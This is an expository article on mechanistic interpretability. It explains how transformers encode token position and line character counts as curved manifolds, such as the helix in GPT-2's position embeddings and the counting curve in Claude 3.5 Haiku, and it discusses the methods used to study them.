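# Curved manifolds for token position and character counts in transformers

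## What a transformer stores and how its geometry is read

The transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, underlies nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of pieces and predicts the next piece. Good predictions often depend on ordered quantities, such as a word's position in the text or the number of characters already on the current line. The format in which a model represents these quantities is learned in training rather than programmed. In several closely studied cases, it is a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the model's internal state. Two of the best-studied examples are a helix in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the curve behind line breaking in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes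 as the attempt to turn a network's learned parameters back into algorithms that people can follow.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model receives text as integers rather than letters. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives each one an integer, which the model uses to look up a vector called the token's embedding. Each layer of the network then adds to each token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

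The residual stream has enough dimensions for layers to write to separate subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents). What a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a "position coordinate", and researchers look for directions and subspaces instead.

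Before a layer reads the stream, it normalises it. Layer normalisation takes a token's vector $z$, subtracts the mean of its entries, and divides by their standard deviation, after which a learned scaling and shift apply:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that layer normalization, before its learned scaling, places every vector on a sphere of fixed radius. Doubling $z$ therefore doesn't change the output. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction of the mean but keep the rescaling. Either way, a layer receives the direction of the whole vector but not its overall length, so a number stored only in that length would be lost.

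Layers come in two kinds. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Attention moves information from one token to another, and each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. A head does two jobs with two different matrices. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") settles which earlier tokens the head attends to. If $x_i$ is the current token's vector and $x_j$ an earlier one, the attention score is

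$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions inside the head, often 64 or 128. One can read the formula as a dot product: $W_{QK}$ transforms one vector, and the score is high if the result points the same way as the other. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") settles what the head copies: it transforms each earlier token's vector, and the head adds the weighted sum to the current token's stream.

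Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". In an induction head, the QK matrix gives a high score to the earlier "Sally", the OV matrix copies it forward, and "Sally" becomes a likely next word. Changing only the OV matrix would change what the head copies but not which tokens it attends to in that layer.

### How order gets in

The score formula does not use the positions of $i$ and $j$ in the text. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, expresses this as an identity. Shuffling the input tokens shuffles plain attention's outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Each word would therefore get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Designers have dealt with this in four ways.

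- The original transformer adds to each embedding a fixed vector of sines and cosines at many frequencies, which Li likens to a set of clocks, fast and slow, whose hands together mark the position.
- GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model from 2018, add a learned position vector, taken from a table with one trained row for each position up to a maximum length.
- Llama, Qwen and Mistral use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the stream and instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that position enters the score only through the distance between the two tokens.
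- Some layers get no position signal, because the causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens, already gives the text a direction; the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that SmolLM3 leaves out RoPE in every fourth layer.

*When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes RoPE as the current default position encoding. Sinusoidal and learned vectors put position in the residual stream from the start, where it can be read directly from the table of vectors. RoPE acts only inside the attention heads, so any trace of absolute position in the stream has to come from the layers.

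### Token position and character count

All these schemes deal in token position, the index of a token in the input. The other quantity followed here is the character count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, define it as the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. One of their test texts is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped so that no line exceeds 40 characters. Here are its first two lines, on the assumption that each word forms one token together with the space before it:

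| First line | Four | score | and | seven | years | ago | our | newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Character count | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 34 | – |

| Second line | fathers | brought | forth | on | this | continent | , | newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
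| Character count | 7 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 39 | 40 | – |

Token position goes up by one with each token and never resets, while the character count goes up by the length of each token and starts again at every line break. If the same two lines came at the end of a long document, "brought" might be at position 5,010, but its character count would still be 15.

The maximum line width here is 40 characters. The line has 34 characters after "our", which leaves 6, and "fathers" with its space needs 8, so the line breaks. A model that predicts this newline correctly isn't given any of these numbers directly. Its input is a list of integers that don't indicate how long each token is, and it has to infer the line width from where the earlier lines ended.

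The character count requires only the length of each token and a running total. It differs from counting the r's in "strawberry", which requires the spelling of the tokens.

### A curve and the space it occupies

If a model represents each value of a quantity, such as token position or character count, as a point in its residual stream, and neighbouring values get neighbouring points, then the points trace out a curve. Here, "manifold" means a smooth curve in activation space along which one quantity varies, though in mathematics the word covers smooth shapes of any dimension.

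A curve like this has two dimensions attached to it, and they are easy to confuse. Its intrinsic dimension is one, since a single number fixes where on the curve a point lies. The number of dimensions it occupies is that of the smallest flat space that contains it, and this can be much larger. A helix makes the difference plain. Take values $t$ from 0 to 100 and place each at

$$h(t) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{25},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{25},\ \tfrac{t}{50} - 1\right)$$

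A single number, $t$, determines a position on a spiral staircase with four full turns, but the staircase spans three dimensions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve for the character count mostly fits into six dimensions.

### The reading tools

A space with thousands of dimensions can't be seen directly, so everything known about these curves comes from a few methods, each of which misses some features of their shape. The helix is a useful test case for these methods because its shape is known in advance.

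A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. When the property is a number, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On the helix, a linear probe for $t$ scores exactly 1 because the third coordinate rises steadily with $t$, but the probe does not reveal the other two coordinates. In a real model, Gurnee and colleagues' linear probe for the character count reached an $R^2$ of 0.985, though the values do not lie along a single line. A linear probe can also score low when every value has its own point. For 100 values spaced evenly around a circle, the best linear probe scores only about 0.61. A high $R^2$ therefore means that some straight direction tracks the value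 well, but it is little evidence of the overall shape.

An accurate probe also does not show that the model uses the information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it establishes a correlation between activations and labels, and that the probe may partly learn the task itself. One check is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how well it does. Probes also find only what researchers look for. Gurnee and colleagues started with probes and made little progress, in hindsight because they had trained them on quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width.

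Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. On the helix it returns three components, but it would also return three for a solid ball, so PCA measures how many dimensions a curve occupies and not its intrinsic dimension. It also ranks directions by variance, and much of the variance in raw activations relates to the content of the text. Researchers who want to see a counting curve therefore average the activations over many tokens that share the same count and run PCA on the averages. This makes the curve easier to see but hides how widely individual tokens scatter around it.

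Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle alone. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. A square table of the similarities between every pair of values gives a picture of the curve that does not depend on the choice of axes. On the helix, the point for $t=50$ has a similarity of 0.97 with its neighbour at 51, −0.96 with the point at 62, almost half a turn away, and 0.89 with the point at 75, a full turn up. This repetition is easy to see in the table, where it appears as stripes parallel to the diagonal. But the table discards length, and if all the vectors share a large common component, every entry comes out close to 1, so one has to subtract the average first. An attention head also compares vectors only after its QK matrix has transformed them, which can change the table entirely.

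Sparse features come from dictionary learning. Models seem to represent more concepts in their activations than there are dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. To try to separate these concepts, a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them, with a penalty for using many. A crosscoder does the same across several layers. Because training uses no labels, the method can find quantities that nobody thought to probe for, and Gurnee and colleagues got past their failed start by using features of this kind. On a curve, the dictionary tends to produce a family of features, each active over one stretch of values, without indicating that they belong to a single object. The reconstruction is also imperfect. Ferrando and colleagues cite estimates that the error accounts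 for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a finding that these errors shift a model's predictions far more than random noise does.

The methods described so far only observe a model, but testing whether it depends on a structure requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a component or subspace, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Removing a random subspace of the same size is a sensible baseline. Ablation can overstate a structure's importance, because setting activations to zero may put the model in a state that no real text would produce, and the damage may then come more from that unusual state than from the lost information. It can also understate the structure's importance, because later layers may compensate for the missing part. A subspace that contains a counting curve could also hold other information. Gurnee and colleagues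 acknowledge this about their own ablation, but argue that the risk is smaller in their case because the character count is active on nearly every token.

Patching replaces part of an activation with a value from elsewhere, often from a run on a different text. To test a counting curve, one can subtract the average vector for the true count, say 42, add the average vector for another count, and see whether the model breaks the line at a different place. If it does, the swapped part carries a count that affects the model's output. This is much better evidence than a probe can give. The test also checks the direction of the effect, since a smaller count should make a break less likely. It does not show how later layers read the curve, and the result holds only for the texts and swaps tested.

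## Ways to encode a number: magnitude, one direction per value, or a curve

Suppose a model has to keep a whole number from 1 to $N$ in its residual stream, such as a character count up to 150. It could store the number as the magnitude of a vector, give each value its own direction, or place the values along a curve. The choice affects how easily later layers can tell two numbers apart and which comparisons an attention head can make.

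### Three codes

A magnitude encoding represents the number $i$ as the vector $i\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction. The vectors all lie on one ray, and the vector for 42 is 42 times as long as the vector for 1.

At the other extreme, each value has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Up to a rotation of the space, the vector for 42 has a 1 in the 42nd coordinate and a 0 in each of the other 149.

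A curve places the values along a smooth path in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is more than one but far less than $N$. The simplest example is a circle, with $i$ at $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ and $\theta_i = 2\pi i/N$. Neighbouring values have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so a unit that responds to one value also responds to those around it. With 150 values on the circle, neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. Suppose ten units are aimed at every fifteenth value, and each responds to any vector within 30 degrees of its own direction. The unit aimed at 45 then covers the values from 33 to 57, every value activates one or two units, and the pattern of activity gives the number. This way of reading points on a curve with overlapping units is called a place code.

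For $N = 150$, with $i$ and $w$ standing for any two values, the codes compare as follows:

| Code | Dimensions | Vector length | Angle between neighbours | Dot product of the vectors for $i$ and $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction | 1 | 1 to 150 | 0° | $i \times w$ |
| One direction per value | 150 | 1 | 90° | 1 if $i = w$, otherwise 0 |
| Circle | 2 | 1 | 2.4° | $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_w)$ |

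A full circle also places 150 next to 1, which is wrong for a character count. A usable code has to leave a gap between the ends or add a dimension, as a helix does.

The same choice comes up in vision networks. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson consider a network that has to represent the orientation of a curved edge. It could use one neuron whose activation gives the angle, or two neurons that give its sine and cosine. Cammarata and colleagues had found that a real vision network instead uses about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations. Olah and Batson compare this difference to the distinction in neuroscience between variable coding, where a unit's activity tracks the quantity, and value coding, where each unit stands for particular values.

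### What one direction per value costs

If each value has its own direction, neighbouring values are as distinct as any other pair. The QK matrix becomes a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair $(i, w)$, so in principle a head could compute any comparison. But this code uses 150 dimensions for one quantity, and a model that breaks lines needs several such quantities. An attention head with 64 or 128 internal dimensions couldn't preserve all 150.

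Gurnee and colleagues add that a code with one direction per value is not robust to noise in the estimate. If a model estimates 43 when the true count is 42, the vector for 43 is orthogonal to the vector for 42. An attention head tuned to 42 then gets a score of zero, just as it would for an estimate of 140. On a curve, a small miscount lands close to the right point and does little harm. Small miscounts are normal. Probes trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations after its second layer had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

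### The case against a single direction

The magnitude direction has the opposite problem: it costs almost nothing in dimensions but separates its values poorly. The argument that Gurnee and colleagues make against it has five steps:

1. The model has to tell neighbouring counts apart over the whole range, because a single character can decide whether the next word fits.
2. Every count is noisy, so the vectors for 41 and 42 have to lie some minimum distance $\delta$ apart.
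3. On a line these gaps add up, so with 150 evenly spaced values the last vector is about 150 times as long as the first.
4. Transformers handle such a range of lengths badly. The alternative is to shrink the gaps, and then noise hides the difference between neighbours.
5. Normalisation makes matters worse. However long the line, its points span at most $\pi$ radians, or half a turn, once a layer has rescaled them to a fixed length.

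The paper doesn't explain why long vectors cause trouble, but a small example shows one reason. Represent a token by the vector $(50, i)$, where $i$ is the character count and 50 stands for everything else in the token's vector. Normalisation leaves only the angle $\arctan(i/50)$. Going from 1 to 2 turns the vector by about 1.1 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only about 0.1 degrees. All 150 counts fit into an arc of 70 degrees, and the model would distinguish the longest counts ten times less well than the shortest. The component for the rest of the token's content also shrinks, from nearly the full length of the normalised vector at a count of 1 to about a third of it at 150.

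Replacing the 50 with another constant doesn't help much. The last step is largest when the constant is 150, and even then it is only 0.19 degrees. Centring the line, so that the counts run from −74.5 to 74.5, raises the smallest step to 0.39 degrees at best. Uneven spacing widens some gaps but narrows others. On a logarithmic scale the vectors stay short, but the gap between 149 and 150 is about a hundredth of the gap between 1 and 2.

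A circle puts neighbouring counts 2.4 degrees apart everywhere, and a curve that winds through more dimensions separates them further. If the curve also goes round a second circle seven times for each trip round the first, neighbours are 12 degrees apart. All the vectors still have the same length, and no other pair of counts is closer together than neighbours are. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah made the general point that neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel, so a model that has to separate them may bend the curve far more than its basic shape requires. He warned that the parts of a curve outside its first few principal components can look like noise and still be essential to the geometry. This extra winding also produces the ripples in measured curves.

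The first step of this argument requires too much precision. If the probes are off by about 5 characters, the early layers can't reliably tell 41 from 42 with any code, and the 150 counts amount to perhaps thirty distinguishable steps, which would fit on a line more easily than 150. A curve still has the advantage, because the same amount of noise blurs fewer values when neighbours are further apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku also tracks the characters remaining near the end of a line, a quantity with a much smaller range. Two dimensions capture 92 per cent of the variance in that curve, while the character count needs six to reach 95 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that resolution determines the number of dimensions, but two curves from one model are weak evidence.

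### What a dot product can compare

Gurnee and colleagues also argue from the computation the model has to perform. To detect that a line is nearly full, an attention head has to compare the character count $i$ at the current token with the line width $w$, which the model stores at the previous newline. The head should attend to that newline when $i$ is slightly less than $w$.

With only a magnitude direction, the attention score can only be a multiple of $i \times w$, where $i$ is the character count and $w$ is the line width. This product has no peak at $i = w$. A count of 45 on a 50-character line gives 2,250 with 5 characters remaining, while a count of 20 on a 120-character line gives 2,400 with 100 remaining. Because the score rises with both numbers, they conclude that it has no natural threshold.

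That conclusion is too strong once the vectors also contain a constant, as they usually can. From $(1, i)$ and $(1, w)$ a QK matrix can produce any score of the form

$$a + b\,i + c\,w + d\,i\,w$$

which includes the plain difference $i - w$. In properly wrapped text $i$ never exceeds $w$, so this difference is largest when the line is full. Softmax then turns it into a threshold: if the scores of the other tokens stay fixed, attention to the newline climbs from near zero to near one as $i$ approaches $w$. A line can therefore support "nearly full". It can't support "about ten characters left", where the score has to fall on both sides of a target. For a fixed $w$ the score is a linear function of the point for $i$, and a linear function can only rise, only fall or stay constant along a straight line.

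A peak requires the points to leave the line, and adding the square of the number is enough:

$$-(i-w)^2 = (1,\ i,\ i^2)\cdot(-w^2,\ 2w,\ -1)$$

The vector on the right is a linear transformation of $(1, w, w^2)$, so a QK matrix can compute the whole expression. Replacing $w$ with $w - 10$ moves the peak to ten characters remaining, and the vector stays linear in $(1, w, w^2)$. The points $(1, i, i^2)$ lie on a parabola, so a helix is not the only curve that works. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, describes $i$ and $i^2$ as crucial for certain lookups by index. It also uses higher powers to make scores grow quickly with sequence length, so that attention settles on one position. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) proposes a parabola-based position code for vision models.

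In a trained model with noisy activations, the growth in vector length is a drawback. The length of $(1, i, i^2)$ goes from 1.7 at $i = 1$ to about 22,500 at $i = 150$, and after normalisation the counts from 20 to 150 lie within 2.5 degrees of each other. Dividing $i$ by 150 first keeps the lengths between 1 and 1.73, but then an error of one character lowers the score by only 1/22,500, and the QK matrix has to magnify that difference along with any noise. A circle avoids this because its vectors all have the same length and their dot product, $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_w)$, peaks at $i = w$. A rotation moves the peak to any other offset.

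Normalisation also bends straight lines. The points $(50, i)$ lie on a line, but normalising them puts them on an arc, where the dot product between two points peaks when they coincide. However, the peak is almost flat. For a line width of 150, a count of 150 scores 1 and a count of 100 scores 0.99. On the circle, the same two counts score 1 and −0.5. The comparison argument therefore partly reduces to the resolution argument, because a normalised line has some curvature but far too little to separate counts well.

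A head can also compare two numbers outside the attention score, by copying one number to the other's token and leaving the comparison to an MLP. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when it picks the larger of two numbers. The model's number representations are curved, but the comparison mostly relies on a single direction for each number. An attention head brings the first number to the second number's token, where the two add up to a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in a plane, and MLP neurons detect which side of the line $y_1 = y_2$ the point falls on. Each neuron does this only for a limited range of values, and neurons in the next layer combine their outputs. When the researchers moved the point around the plane, the model's answer changed as predicted. They claim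 only that the plane is sufficient to change the answer, since the model may also compute it in other ways. Still, the result shows that an MLP can compute "greater than" without using a curve.

### Place cells and boundary cells

The term "place code" comes from research on animals. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The areas they respond to overlap, and together the active cells indicate where the animal is. Boundary cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance from a wall or other edge. Gurnee and colleagues compare place cells to a family of ten sparse features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that covers the range of character counts, and boundary cells to another family that responds to the distance from the end of the line.

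The features for longer character counts cover wider ranges, which is another parallel with how people perceive number. People tell 5 objects from 6 more easily than 55 from 56, and the brain's responses to number become broader as the number grows. Something similar may hold for numbers written in text. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that language models compress these numbers roughly logarithmically, but leave them locally straight enough for linear probes to work. Wider ranges mean coarser resolution, so at long counts the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku still has some of a line's difficulty in separating nearby values.

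The analogy is imperfect, as the researchers themselves say. A place cell is a physical neuron that an electrode can record, while the counting features are directions that dictionary learning finds in a space whose axes have no special meaning. These features also share six dimensions, which makes distant features interfere with each other. Overlapping response ranges are a natural solution for any system representing a continuous quantity with many units, so the resemblance is little evidence of a shared mechanism. Language models also don't use this code for every ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports features that tile bracket depth in Google's Gemma-2 models, but no coherent curve for the magnitude of numbers in text.

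### Length as confidence

If all points on a curve are the same distance from the origin, direction alone encodes the number, so length can encode something else. In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah treats the length of such a vector as the intensity of the feature and a change of angle as a change in its meaning. Gurnee and colleagues apply this to the character count, taking the nearest point on the curve as the estimate and the length of the activation's projection into the counting subspace as the confidence in that estimate.

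The difference matters because attention heads output weighted sums. Suppose a head gives half its attention to a newline that records a width of 100 and half to a token that records no width. With a magnitude direction, the output is 50, the same as if the head had attended only to a width of 50. On the circle, the output still points to 100 but has half the usual length. The output also gets shorter when the head mixes different widths. An even mixture of 40 and 60 points to 50 at 91 per cent of full length, and an even mixture of 20 and 95, which lie on opposite sides of the circle, cancels out. With a magnitude direction, the mixture of 20 and 95 would be 57.5, with no sign of the conflict.

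Layer normalisation doesn't necessarily erase this signal, because the count is only one part of the token's vector and normalisation preserves its size relative to the other parts. It is unknown whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this signal, because Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model accounts for uncertainty in its counting.

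## The helix in GPT-2's learned position embeddings

Such a curve is easiest to look for in GPT-2, because its position embeddings are stored in a table that anyone can download. The table has 1,024 rows, one for each position from 0 to 1,023, and in the smallest GPT-2 each row is a vector of 768 numbers. The rows start out random and nothing in the architecture links one row to the next, so any order among them comes from training.

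### What the plot shows

Adam Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on the matrix's rows and plotted them on the first three principal components. The points form a helix that runs from the early positions to the late ones. The plot uses only the model's weights, so the curve is visible without running text through the model and averaging over many tokens.

In GPT-2 small, these three components explain about 90 per cent of the variance among the rows. The remaining tenth could still matter, as Olah's warning about small components implies.

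The rows for positions 0 and 1,023 don't fit the helix. Yedidia leaves position 0 out of his plots because it is always an outlier, and he couldn't explain why position 1,023 is one too. The likely reason is that its row hardly gets trained. No later token can attend to the final position, and if the training text comes in blocks of exactly 1,024 tokens, that position has no next token to predict. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* finds a helix in its model too, and its plot shows position 1,023 almost exactly at the centre, as one would expect if training barely changed that row.

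In OpenAI's models, the helix looks frayed at the early positions. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 rows, the fraying disappeared and three principal components explained substantially more of the variance. A separate PCA of those 100 rows showed them spread widely apart. Position may matter more near the start of a text, where one more token greatly changes the available context.

Yedidia compared nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained on a public imitation of OpenAI's data. All but the largest, GPT-2 XL, have a clear helix. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops than OpenAI's, and three components explain less of their variance.

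### Similarity that falls and then oscillates

A helix implies a particular pattern of similarity between positions. Let $t$ be the position, counted from the middle of the table, and let the curve be

$$p(t) = (r\cos\omega t,\ r\sin\omega t,\ c\,t)$$

where $r$ is the radius, $\omega$ the angle the curve turns per position and $c$ the climb per position. The dot product of two points is then

$$p(s)\cdot p(t) = r^2\cos\omega(s-t) + c^2\,s\,t$$

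The cosine term depends only on the distance between the positions. It falls until they are half a turn apart, rises until they are a full turn apart, and then repeats. The other term is positive when both positions lie on the same side of the middle and negative when they lie on opposite sides, so on average it lowers the similarity of distant positions. Together, the two terms make similarity oscillate with distance while declining overall.

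People had noticed this pattern before anyone plotted the helix. Yedidia credits a Reddit post that observed that single coordinates of the embedding table look like sine waves, and Lukas Finnevden, who had spotted the periodic similarity between rows. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, had already published similarity tables for several models. GPT-2's table had clear periodic stripes, while BERT's showed similarity between nearby positions and no explainable pattern at longer distances. BERT's table also had a break at position 128, because its training used texts of 128 tokens in the first stage and 512 in the second.

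Wang and Chen also used linear regression to predict the position from each row. Over 512 positions, the average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and 34.14 for BERT. A linear probe can recover position from a helix just as well as from a straight line, so GPT-2's small error doesn't imply that its embeddings lie on a line.

Wang and Chen attribute the difference between the models to their training tasks. BERT and RoBERTa predict hidden words from the text on both sides, which may only require knowing which tokens are nearby. GPT-2 predicts each word from only the text to its left. Training details also matter. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with smaller batches, its similarity table looked much like BERT's.

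### Lengths and angles

In GPT-2, the position vectors and token embeddings share the residual stream but mostly occupy different directions, which limits interference between them. Yedidia found that the token embeddings of GPT-2 small have little of their length in the helix's three dimensions. More broadly, about 30 directions capture nearly all of the position table, and they largely coincide with the directions in which token embeddings vary least. The first layer's query and key matrices respond strongly to the leading position directions, while its MLP is almost insensitive to them. That makes sense if attention is the part of the layer that needs position information.

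Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the highest cosine similarity between any token embedding and any position vector is 0.15, an angle of about 81 degrees. It occurs for a "glitch" token, one of a few vocabulary entries that the model handles strangely. Gibson also plotted the lengths of the position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and found that they vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. The two-layer model has the same pattern, with longer vectors at the start and nearly constant lengths afterwards.

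Gibson connects these two facts through layer normalisation, which divides the sum of token and position vectors by its length. If $E$ is the token embedding and $P_i$ the vector for position $i$, and the two are perpendicular, that length is

$$|E + P_i| = \sqrt{|E|^2 + |P_i|^2}$$

Suppose the token embedding has length 3, and the position vector has length 1 at one place in the text and 4 at another. The divisor is then 3.2 at the first place and 5 at the second, so the same word's embedding enters the first layer with 95 per cent of the normalised length at the first place and only 60 per cent at the second. If all position vectors have the same length, the divisor depends only on the word, and the model can process the word in the same way wherever it appears. The formula assumes that the two vectors are at right angles, but if they have equal length and a cosine of 0.15, the true divisor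 is only 7 per cent larger than the formula gives.

A perfect helix centred on the origin would violate this condition, since its points get farther from the origin towards both ends. To stay near the surface of a sphere, the helix has to narrow as it moves away from the middle. One reader of Yedidia's post suggested that a pressure towards vectors of constant length would favour a helix with a varying radius, and noted that some of his plots seem to show this shape.

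### Other models with learned position tables

The helix is common but not universal among models with a learned position table. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) computed the average cosine similarity at each distance for several families of models, including Meta's OPT and its science model Galactica.

| Model | Training text | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Web pages | Strong, regular oscillation |
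| OPT-350M | General text | Oscillation like GPT-2's |
| OPT-125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | General text | No regular oscillation |
| Galactica-125M and 1.3B | Academic papers | Oscillation |
| Galactica-6.7B | Academic papers | Closer to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot-110M | Python code | Oscillation, but different from GPT-2's |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | Python code | Different from CodeParrot-110M and from the GPT-2 of the same size |
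| GPT-2 124M, retrained | Neuroscience articles | Weak decline to below zero by about 450 tokens, then back to zero |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because OPT's position embeddings are periodic at 350 million parameters but not at 125 million or 1.3 billion. Architecture alone doesn't explain them either, since the same GPT-2 design produces a different curve when the training text changes. GPT-2 models retrained on neuroscience articles had much the same weak pattern whether the text ran forwards, backwards or in scrambled order. Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations help the model or are an artefact of training.

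GPT-2 XL has no clear helix in Yedidia's plots, but the similarities between its position embeddings oscillate strongly in Luo and Love's. The two results are compatible, because oscillating similarity only requires some periodic components, which may be spread over more than three dimensions. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, found such components in twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT (a compact variant that uses the same weights in every layer). Three components hold between 23 and 50 per cent of the variance in their position tables, far less than in GPT-2 small, and it takes four to ten components to hold half of it. In ALBERT these components come in pairs, like the sine and cosine of one rotation. The base model's strongest frequencies correspond to 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions. Its table therefore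 combines several circles, with the low-frequency ones marking the rough position and the high-frequency ones separating neighbours.

The evidence from small models is mixed. The two-layer model has a helix, but Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, reports none in an 89-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. That model's position vectors change smoothly with position and look quite unlike the fixed sine waves of the original transformer. However, Halvdansson plotted similarities and individual coordinates rather than principal components, so the paper could have missed a helix.

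A helix can also form in a model whose position vectors are fixed rather than learned. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) examines a small translation model with fixed sine-wave position vectors, whose variance is spread over many components. After the model's encoder layers, the positional part of the activations forms a compact three-dimensional helix. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), by Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, shows that GPT-2's helix remains visible in its middle layers.

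### Why a helix?

Yedidia guessed that circular patterns may be easy for transformers to work with, but offered no other explanation. The replies to his post contain most of the ideas that people have proposed since.

One possible explanation for the helix is that it makes shifting by a fixed number of positions simple. Attention heads often need to do this because many patterns in text depend on how far apart two tokens are. Moving $k$ positions along a helix always means turning by the angle $\omega k$ and climbing by $ck$, whatever the starting point. The same operation therefore works everywhere in the text, and attention heads that attend to the previous token can use it. But this doesn't explain why the curve bends. As one reply points out, a line is a helix that doesn't curve, and shifting along a line is even simpler.

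The bounded length of the embeddings helps explain the helix, as it did the curve for character counts. After normalisation, neighbours would be at most 0.18 degrees apart on average if the 1,024 positions lay on a straight line, compared with about 3.5 degrees on a helix with ten turns. According to another reply, even a slight pressure in training towards smaller weights would favour such compact shapes.

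If one linear operation per step carries every point to its successor, each coordinate of the curve must be a combination of sine waves, powers of $t$ and exponentials. If the position vectors must also have constant length, only sine waves and constants remain, which means circles traversed at one or more speeds. ALBERT's table comes close to this. GPT-2's helix also fits if the slow climb along its axis is part of a circle that takes more than 1,024 positions to complete, though nobody has shown that it is.

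Another explanation is based on the statistics of text. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves that this kind of symmetry produces circles and smooth curves in word embeddings. The theorem is about words, but it might extend to position embeddings, because training text usually starts at an arbitrary point in a document, so the language at position 300 is much like the language at position 700. The symmetry fails at the start of the text, where tokens have little context, and GPT-2's helix also becomes irregular there.

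The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and it is strongest for the claim that models treat position as relative. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, showed that dot products between ALBERT's position vectors depend mostly on distance, and more so in versions trained for longer. The same holds for the effect of position on attention scores in ALBERT's first layer. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) shifted the positions of all tokens in a few short prompts to GPT-2, such as "The capital of France is", and the top prediction stayed the same for moderate shifts. GPT-2 was less stable under these shifts than models with RoPE, which is designed to be unaffected by them.

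A test by Wang and Chen also suggests that GPT-2's position embeddings form a helix. They trained new models from scratch with existing position tables, but used only every fourth row. Every fourth point on a helix still lies on a helix, only with larger steps, and a new model can learn the larger rotation. With GPT-2's table, skipping rows barely changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, which went from 25.83 to 25.74 on the larger of two datasets. With BERT's table, it jumped from 12.45 to 323.12. Some of this difference may come from the task, because the BERT table went into a model that predicts hidden words and the GPT-2 table into one that predicts the next word.

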